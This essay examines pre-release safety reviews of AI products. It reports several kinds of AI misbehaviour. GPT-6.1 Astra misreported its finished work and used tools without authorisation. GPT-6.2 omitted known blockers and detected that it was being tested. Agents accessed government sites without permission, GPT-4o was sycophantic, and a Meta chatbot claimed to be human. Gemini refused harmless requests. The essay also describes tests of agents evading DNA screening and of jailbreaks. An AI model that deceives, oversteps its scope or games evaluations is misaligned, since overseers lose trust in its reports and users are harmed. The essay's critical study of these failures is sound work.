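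The length of system cards makes this harder. Free Systems lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, which would take an average reader about two hours. Mowshowitz reads such cards in full, but his reviews omit the many parts that look as he expected. His readers benefit from his judgment about what matters but also depend on it. Free Systems also turns the cards into Pokémon-style trading cards so that people can compare models. A nurse choosing between two chatbots would probably find a trading card easier to use, but it can't include every condition under which a test result holds.

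Even people who read documentation carefully may not know what to do with it. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which some practitioners received documentation about a dataset and others didn't. Those who received it were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, though the others often noticed the same problems once a researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan. In their wider review, Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance of AI. A release rule could supply the plan, because the company would have decided in advance what to do about a bad result.

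## What have reviews stopped or changed before release?

Microsoft and OpenAI have described launches that they cancelled, restricted or altered after a review or test. Some cases are better documented than others, and a company could drop a product for commercial reasons and credit safety afterwards, so the table grades the evidence that a review or test caused each change.

| Product or request | What changed | Evidence that a review or test caused it |
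|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's biology safeguards | OpenAI made the model itself refuse dangerous requests | Very strong: an outside tester gives dates and figures from before and after |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release | Strong: a named executive describes the failures, but gives no scores |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI strengthened protections against cyberattacks | Strong: its own rules required this after the test results |
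| MAI-Image-1 | Microsoft blocked more images that might show children | Strong: Microsoft links the change to a specific test, but gives no figures |
| Smart Impression | Microsoft left it off by default and required a radiologist's approval | Fairly strong: Microsoft says its reviewers' requirements led to this |
| Facial recognition for police patrols | Microsoft declined the request | Moderate: Microsoft credits its review but gives few details |
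| Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health | Microsoft added safeguards | Weak: they fit the risks that reviewers found, but the teams might have added them anyway |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the launch because its researchers raised concerns during internal tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects.

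One problem was honesty. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. A coding agent with this fault might report that it had tested a program when it had only written it. The other problem was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

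OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story by Beaumont (2026), reports that the model had also become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against its unauthorised behaviour. This fault was probably hard to fix, because the persistence that helps an agent get past ordinary obstacles can also lead it to bypass restrictions it should respect.

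The case is good evidence that testing can stop a release, because a named executive gave specific reasons and OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. But the tests may not have been the only reason, and the same results might have led to a different decision at another time. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, under pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers still had a new model.

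Jain gave no test scores or pass mark, and it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation or who made the final decision. The published thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, but not lying to a user about finished work, the fault that led OpenAI to stop this release. The decision is reassuring about the people involved, but it gives outsiders little idea of what would stop the next release.

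### What OpenAI released instead

In news reports, Beaumont calls OpenAI's decision a delay, while Zeff says the company was scrapping the model's release to work on the safety of later, more capable models. On 26 October OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model with the same version number. The addendum includes tests of whether Terra deceives users and respects warnings.

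OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the new model for customers' "hardest projects", where persistence is most valuable.

It is less clear whether the new model had overcome the old one's faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz, the card puts GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol at about the level of GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might say a sales report is finished without mentioning that it couldn't open two of the spreadsheets. This fault is very similar to the dishonesty that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

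Without a published limit, readers can't tell whether the fault was milder in GPT-6.2 Astra or OpenAI judged that the model's other results made up for it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned, so matching it doesn't reassure him. If each model only has to be about as well behaved as the last, one bad release lowers the standard for all the later ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A model that behaves better under test could pass a review it would have failed on its behavior in real use. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model with known faults from customers, but it's less certain that the model they received seven weeks later was much more honest.

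### Safeguards that changed after tests

The best-documented change concerns GPT-6.2 Astra's biology safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order screen the requested sequences to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tests whether AI agents can get around this screening. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on this test, so it matters a great deal whether the released model refuses to help.

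OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that block them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what happened when OpenAI switched the classifiers off to test the model's own refusals.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | It reports its first findings: with the classifiers off, the model refuses only 2.1% of the requests |
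| 6 November | OpenAI supplies new versions; with the classifiers off, the updated model refuses 100% |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The first result was much worse than those of earlier models, which had refused every request in this test. Sometimes the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. SecureBio points out that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

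Even without the fix, ordinary customers would probably not have got this help, because the classifiers blocked every such request in the versions with full safeguards. With the fix, the model's own refusals would still be in place if someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for trusted customers.

The perfect score calls for some caution because OpenAI had just heard about the test. OpenAI may have fixed the general problem or only the kind of request that SecureBio reported, and testing a new set of requests would help to tell which. SecureBio had no power to hold back the release, so the change depended on OpenAI choosing to act on its findings. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have postponed the launch if the update had failed.

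After tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI made another late change to the models, adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly solved the problem.

OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections before releasing the model on 3 September.

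OpenAI released a model that could attack well-protected computers but held back one that misreported its own work. This makes some sense, because a company can try to block requests for cyberattacks, but a false report that a program works looks much like a true one. If OpenAI can't reliably tell such reports apart, it has to improve the model itself.

### Microsoft's image generators

Microsoft improved the filters for MAI-Image-1 late in development. The team had removed explicit violence and child abuse imagery from the training data before its first tests. It later added filters and extra detectors, then tried the model on a public benchmark. The improved filters blocked further images, leaving only very ambiguous ones.

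The team then looked at child safety and found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them. Microsoft gives the example of a request for people jumping on a trampoline. Testing with hostile prompts could easily miss this problem, and a filter that checks only the prompt would not flag the request, so testers had to look at the pictures.

Microsoft made the filter more sensitive so that children would appear less often, both overall and in worrying situations. It accepted that the stricter setting would also block some harmless images, but it does not say how many, so readers can't tell how much usefulness it gave up.

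Suppose 20 out of 10,000 requests would produce a worrying image of a child. The filter's original setting blocks 14 of them, along with 50 harmless images. The stricter setting blocks 18, along with 250 harmless images. The change blocks four more worrying images and 200 more harmless ones, a ratio of 50 to one. Many people would accept that, even if it annoyed a parent who wanted a picture for a birthday invitation. If the ratio were 5,000 to one, Microsoft might do better to build a more accurate filter.

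MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters, and a manual review of its images gave the developers no reason to change them. But Microsoft added extra safeguards on Foundry, including a stricter filter for images of children, after a second round of tests that it ran centrally.

These cases are evidence that testing works, but weaker evidence that independent review does. Microsoft says assessment teams examined the results at each release checkpoint, but it doesn't describe them demanding anything the developers had resisted.

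### Uses that Microsoft declined

A California police department asked Microsoft for real-time facial recognition in officers' body and dashboard cameras for use on patrol. Microsoft refused and called the use "premature". According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, an account of a 2023 Microsoft report, the sensitive-use review helped the company conclude that society first needed to discuss facial recognition and pass laws on it.

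The request was an obvious one to refuse. If the software wrongly matched a passer-by to a wanted person, an officer might stop or arrest her within seconds, with little time to check. Microsoft also gave up fairly little by refusing, since it was turning down a customer's request rather than abandoning a finished product. The case is therefore weaker evidence that reviewers could stop a product that was ready to launch.

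Microsoft said it had also declined other projects because they did not fit its Responsible AI Standard and principles well enough. Biometric Update gives no number or details, so it is unclear whether any were as serious as the police request, or whether the company would have dropped some of them anyway.

Microsoft sells its custom voice service only to customers it approves, including AT&T. It also requires the speaker's consent and uses technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes part in creating the synthetic voice. These limits address the main danger, that someone could copy a person's voice without permission, while still letting businesses use actors who have agreed. Biometric Update doesn't make clear which of the limits came from a sensitive-use review.

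### Why the number of reviews doesn't measure their effect

Microsoft doesn't say how many of its 450 or more sensitive-use reviews in the year to June 2026 ended in a refusal, delay or change. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and IBM don't appear to publish such counts either. The public therefore hears mainly about cases that companies choose to describe or journalists discover.

Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because seriously harmful products may be rare. Suppose one product in 200 would cause serious harm if released unchanged. A year of 450 reviews would then include about two such products, and reviewers who caught half of them would catch about one.

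The next table compares this process with a much better one and a much worse one. The chance that reviewers catch no harmful products is (1 − *c*/200)⁴⁵⁰, where *c* is the share of harmful products that reviewers catch.

| Share caught | Expected catches in a year | Expected misses | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 80% |

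An excellent process would catch nothing in about one year out of eight, and a very poor one would catch something in one year out of five. If a company reported exactly one catch in a year, that would be weak evidence of how good its process is, because the chance of this result is 27% for the excellent process, 37% for the middle one and 18% for the very poor one.

More years of data would help, but nobody knows how many of the products were harmful to begin with. Reviewers who catch a quarter of the harmful products when one in 100 is harmful would be expected to catch as many as reviewers who catch half when one in 200 is harmful. A company would also need to count the serious harms that its reviewers missed, and some of those may never become known.

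Counting refusals also misses much of what reviewers do. The count falls when a team that expects a refusal drops its idea before submitting it, and it may also fall when early advice turns a dangerous product into an acceptable one. Changes are more common, so a count of them is less subject to chance, but it would mean very little if a new sentence on a help page counted as much as a block on unapproved radiology reports. Companies could instead publish separate counts for refusals, delays, restrictions, new safeguards and changes to documents.

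A company could better measure reviewers' skill by slipping 40 invented submissions with known serious faults into the normal queue. If reviewers caught 20, the catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. That is precise enough to rule out a rate of 90%, and the company wouldn't have to wait for anyone to get hurt. The invented cases would have to be as subtle as real ones, which may be the hardest part.

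### Whether impact assessments help teams foresee harm

Reviewers often rely on the product team's impact assessment, so they may miss a danger the team didn't think of. An experiment could measure how much completing an assessment helps teams identify harms. Researchers would give many teams the same product description and randomly assign some of them to complete an impact assessment. Experts who don't know which teams completed one would then judge the harms each team listed. The researchers would need to count serious harms separately, because a form with 30 boxes may lead teams to list more harms without identifying more serious ones.

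The trial of DocML by Bhat and colleagues is close to this design, although it tested help with writing model cards rather than impact assessments. Three of the 16 participants added information about ethics, and all three were using DocML, but that could easily be luck. If the tool had no effect and the same three would have added the information anyway, all three would have ended up in the DocML group about one time in ten.

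The trial also measured only what people wrote on a card, so it doesn't show whether they changed the product. An impact assessment could help a team foresee that nurses will stop reading an assistant's drafts carefully, and the team could still release the assistant without addressing the problem. To find out whether the forms prevent harm, researchers would have to follow the products to release and compare the safeguards each group of teams built.

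## Why have harmful products passed review?

A harmful product can reach the public even if the company has a review process. Executives may overrule the reviewers or launch without asking them. The company's own rules may permit the harm, or the reviewers may test for the wrong things. The right fix depends on which of these happened, since better tests won't make a company much safer if its executives ignore its reviewers.

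Some harmful products may have been released without review, in which case no reviewer failed. The table shows the public record for seven cases.

| Product | Review before release | How the harm got through |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Yes: a written risk evaluation | Google launched despite the evaluation |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes: automated tests, hands-on checks and a trial with users | OpenAI trusted users' ratings over its testers' unease |
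| Bing chatbot test in India, 2022 | Required, but not completed in time | Microsoft began the test before the safety board approved the model |
| Meta's chatbots, 2025 | Yes: staff approved written standards | The standards allowed it |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Some testing, with few public details | Google corrected one fault without checking enough for the opposite one |
| Microsoft's Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Safeguards described, but no published review | Ordinary requests produced violent and sexualised images |
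| Grok's image editing, 2025–26 | None on the public record | Unknown |

### Google's Bard

Shortly before Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, it asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and there was a similar complaint about scuba diving. In February, an employee had begged colleagues not to launch it, in an internal group message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. These details come from *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

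Members of Google's responsible innovation group concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it might cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, overruled them, according to Bloomberg's sources. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but the reviewers had no veto in either.

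Google was in a hurry because of ChatGPT. Its leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, and that month Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores its products in several categories before release. She said child safety would still need 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness. Bloomberg doesn't explain what the percentages measure. A company can reasonably accept an imperfect score if it has worked out how the shortfall will affect users, but it can't learn that from a rival's launch.

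Employees also said leaders expected the public to forgive faults in products that Google called "experiments". That label does little to protect people who follow the chatbot's diving advice.

Bloomberg reported no injury from Bard's answers, so the case is good evidence that Google overrode a warning but weaker evidence that the reviewers had judged the danger correctly. Some employees believed the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. One of those teams had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs.

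Many other Google products could have launched without such a warning, because ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud, according to two employees who spoke to Bloomberg. Research on sensitive topics such as biometrics or children did require a review by Gennai's team. Google has since described executive reviews of finished applications and separate testers for its most capable models. These measures would make it harder to launch a chatbot without review, but Google could still launch one against reviewers' advice.

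### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a much vaguer warning in April 2025, before it updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

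The fault began in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and trains the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time would probably have missed the problem.

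The combined model then generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. The company had no launch test for it. OpenAI decided to go ahead because of the good results from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

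The A/B test was a poor guide because people often like being agreed with, even when it hurts them. If a user tells a chatbot that she has stopped taking her medication and it congratulates her, she may well press thumbs-up. Small tests also miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A harm affecting one user in 100,000 would affect 5,000 of them, but a test with 20,000 users would most likely include no one affected.

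OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how many people the update harmed, or how badly.

The tests that could block a launch at OpenAI had mostly concerned malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress. It later promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them precisely and users like the model. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

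Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept the promise. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model misreported its own work. Under the older process, OpenAI might have recorded that problem and still launched the model.

Deciding what to do is harder when a tester has only a bad feeling. Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many models that turn out fine, and a company that cancelled them all would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a few days while the testers collected examples of what bothered them. With enough examples side by side, someone might have recognised the flattery.

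### The Bing test in India

Microsoft says that in 2021 it and OpenAI set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which would review models above certain capability thresholds before their first release or use in a product. The board reviewed GPT-4, but Microsoft had apparently already tried a version of the model on the public.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that he had been told Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. He also said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. The board then heard that Bing was behaving strangely towards users but, according to Kokotajlo, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

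Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved GPT-4 before Microsoft first released it in early 2023. Microsoft later admitted that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval, according to a letter two members of Congress sent to OpenAI in August 2024 (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

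The main fact is therefore fairly well established, even though Kokotajlo knew of it only second-hand. It is less clear how many people used the model, who at Microsoft allowed the test, or whether the safety board would have refused if Microsoft had asked for approval.

It's also unclear how much of Bing's strange behaviour came from GPT-4. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. A user there reported hostile replies in November 2022, according to Fortune (2023). The Microsoft executive in charge of Bing later tweeted that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year without such complaints, then conceded that his team had missed some.

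Microsoft introduced the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot said it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Fortune (2023) reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had already released the chatbot outside the lab and a user had complained, so this is a weak defence here, though it may be true of some faults. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges because the model's answers tended to become confused in long ones.

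*Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises companies for testing on the public at all. It quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, who argued that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab. Mehdi has a point, and Microsoft now releases many products in stages for this reason. But a public trial is much easier to defend if someone has approved it beforehand and complaints reach a person who can stop the next stage. The trial in India lacked this approval, and at least one serious complaint went unnoticed.

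### What OpenAI's directors heard about reviews

Reviewers can also lose influence if their decisions are misreported to the people above them. In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes this and adds that Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India.

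Toner said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", so they could hardly know how well those processes worked (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied that an independent review had found that the directors did not fire Altman over product safety. That reply does not address her claim that he gave them inaccurate information.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar incident in May 2026, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a rival company, but she testified under threat of perjury.

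Most of this would not happen if reviewers signed their decisions and sent them directly to everyone who relies on them. If the rules had required the lawyers' written approval, Murati would not have needed to ask Altman what the lawyers thought.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI reviewed the original GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, but testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal. It was the company's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework. Someone involved later admitted, "We basically failed at the process", which Futurism used as a headline. Warren and Trahan quote another former employee who thought the safety work was "rushed and not very solid". OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

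Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, and no known catastrophe followed. The short deadline could still have been dangerous with a different model. A tester who notices something odd on the sixth day has one day left to find out whether it is a quirk or a serious fault, and by then the company may have invited the press. Evaluators who know that the launch date won't move also have less reason to look for problems.

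### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta's reviewers approved rules that permitted harmful chatbot behavior. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

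According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The permitted examples were written in plain language, so anyone who read the relevant pages knew what they were approving. Perhaps some approvers read them and accepted them. Others may have signed a very long document assuming a colleague had checked that part. It is unclear from Reuters' report which of these happened, and adding a fifth group of approvers might only have made people more likely to assume that someone else had checked.

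Once the standards were in force, later checks against them would have repeated the mistake. A tester who compared a chatbot's flirtation with a 13-year-old against the standards would have marked it acceptable. Meta was automating many of its product risk reviews that same year, but even software that applied the standards perfectly would have approved the conversation.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but removed the examples only after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and acknowledged that Meta had not enforced its rules consistently. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to stop discussing self-harm and eating disorders with them.

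Reuters did not identify a child whom the rule had harmed, but on the same day it reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties. A flirtatious Meta chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell while hurrying to meet her and died of his injuries. The passages Meta removed were about children, and the standards still allowed romantic role-play with adults.

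Meta could probably have caught the passage on children by showing the draft to child-protection specialists who had no stake in how long people spend chatting. Microsoft's rules for emotionally sensitive products require teams to stop an AI from behaving as if it were human. A rule like that might have helped Wongbandue if the team had enforced it.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google launched a new feature that generated images of people in its Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused the feature about three weeks later.

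Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the cause in a blog post. Image generators often draw the same sort of person repeatedly, so Google had tuned this one to show a range of people. That works for a request for someone walking a dog, who could be of any ethnicity, but Google had not allowed for requests where a range is obviously wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

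Google had evidently checked for too little ethnic variety in the images and corrected it, but it had not tested enough for variety where it didn't belong. If every request in a test is like the one for a dog walker, a model that always varies ethnicity gets a perfect score. A few dozen requests for particular historical figures and events would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, later said the mistake was mainly due to a lack of thorough testing.

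It is not publicly known whether any reviewer at Google warned about this before launch or who approved the release. The images offended and misled people but caused no reported physical harm. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were unacceptable and promised changes to the launch process, with better evaluations and more red teaming. Google resumed generating images of people that August, at first only for paying users.

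### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft who did not work on the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, began testing it in his own time in December 2023. He told CNBC in March 2024 that ordinary requests could produce disturbing pictures. A request for a car accident might return an image of a sexualised woman beside the wreck, and the phrase "pro-choice" produced images of demons and infants.

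Tests with hostile prompts can easily miss this kind of fault, though Microsoft caught a similar one in the later MAI-Image-1 before release.

Jones reported his findings inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI because Copilot Designer used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He wanted Microsoft to remove the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone.

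Microsoft answered that it had proper channels for such reports and appreciated employees who tested its technology. Within days of CNBC's story, it blocked several of the requests, including "pro-choice", but a request for a car accident still returned bloody images. Blocking individual phrases is quick, but it leaves the model unchanged, and a user can get around it with a synonym.

No sensitive-use review of Copilot Designer appears to be public. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had built safeguards for its image generator with OpenAI, so its staff had thought about some of the dangers. They may have missed these images, or seen a few and considered them rare enough to accept. The evidence about what happened after release is much better. An employee reported specific faults through the official channels, and Microsoft blocked the phrases involved only after he had gone to the press.

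### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. They replied to a woman's post asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok often published the altered picture publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

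Musk said in mid-January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. By then, X had stopped non-paying users from generating images through Grok's replies, and it later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In April, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that Musk was presenting himself as a champion of AI safety in his trial against OpenAI, but that the trial had not yet touched on Grok's explicit images of children or its nonconsensual images of adults.

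There appears to be no public record of a review of Grok's editing feature before its release. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them, as EU law requires of very large platforms. Unless such an assessment becomes public, any claim that reviewers missed the danger or that executives overruled them is a guess.

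The harm was foreseeable. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for its image and video generator since the previous summer. Microsoft's criteria require a sensitive-use review when foreseeable misuse could cause serious psychological injury. A reviewer who uploaded ordinary photos of people for ten minutes would probably have found the problem, but a capability-based review aimed at weapons and cyberattacks would have given reviewers no reason to run that test.

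### What staff told researchers

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 responsible AI practitioners from 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted on AI harms mainly under outside pressure, such as bad press or demands from a regulator. Some did their responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. Employers often measured staff by product results. On that measure, someone who prevents a scandal may have nothing to show at the end of the year, unlike a colleague who ships a feature.

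*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 technology workers and focuses on those responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers wanted numbers, and harm to users was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up relationships that ethics staff relied on. A reviewer might spend months winning an engineering manager's trust, only for that manager to move to another division. Workers who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

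Ordinary engineers don't seem to have much more power. *It's about Power* (Widder et al., 2023) draws on a survey of 115 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and interviews with 21. Even relatively senior engineers often could not get a concern resolved, and some stayed silent because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs.

For *Organization Matters*, a newer study of generative AI, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red teamers from various organisations. They found resistance and inertia inside those organisations, and harms to vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release. The red teamers best placed to anticipate such harms could themselves be marginalised at work. This fits the GPT-4o update, where some people at the company sensed the fault but the company gave more weight to the numbers.

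Winecoff and Bogen found similar obstacles to ethical action in the studies they reviewed. They chose the studies for relevance rather than by fixed rules, and both work for an advocacy group, so their review is better evidence that these obstacles recur than of how common they are.

The interview studies have the same limit. People who feel ignored may be more eager to talk to a researcher, and a product manager might remember the same disputes very differently. The researchers also didn't compare companies' products, so they can't say whether reviewers with more authority prevent more harm. Still, four groups of researchers using different samples heard about similar pressures, which also appear in the accounts from Google and OpenAI. One former Google employee told Bloomberg that managers discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this affected the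 employee's performance review.

OpenAI employees could have very large financial incentives not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million when he left in April 2024, and that he risked losing them by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI. After Vox revealed these agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would drop the clauses. It had introduced an anonymous hotline in March 2024. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received and what happened to them. The answers would be better evidence of its usefulness than the fact that it exists.

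### What reviewers inside a company can do

Internal reviewers have a great advantage over outsiders because they see the product while the company can still change it easily. Google's staff knew about Bard's dangerous answers before launch, and the public learned of their objections a month after it. OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update before any ordinary customer had used it. Outside evaluators can sometimes get comparable access, but METR needed about eleven weeks inside Anthropic to check part of one report, and few companies would allow that for every product.

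Insiders also know whom to persuade. The reviewers of Microsoft's Smart Impression didn't need a public campaign to help make sure that radiologists approve each draft. Even during Google's code red, Gennai told her group that engineers had to meet the full standard for child safety. She may have protected that standard better by giving way on others than by resigning, although users whom the chatbot treated unfairly might object to that trade-off.

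A reviewer's access usually depends on the company being reviewed. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both worked on the original model card paper, co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed out Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over research on fairness. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, called the period that followed "a scary time". She described the job as being hired to say that a product isn't ready for the public, which means slowing everyone else down.

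Confidentiality is another problem. Warren and Trahan noted that OpenAI's employees seemed to air their safety concerns publicly only after a product's release. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who advised Kokotajlo's group, pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who thinks a chatbot is dangerous may have nothing illegal to report, especially in a country with few AI laws.

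A company could keep the advantages of internal review and reduce the risk to its staff by requiring whoever decides on a launch to read the reviewers' original conclusion and answer it in writing. The reviewers could have their names removed if they wish. Google's leaders received an analysis of Bard's risks that Gennai had added to, but it is unclear whether they saw her staff's conclusion that the chatbot wasn't ready.

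## Can review before release cover agents and products that change later?

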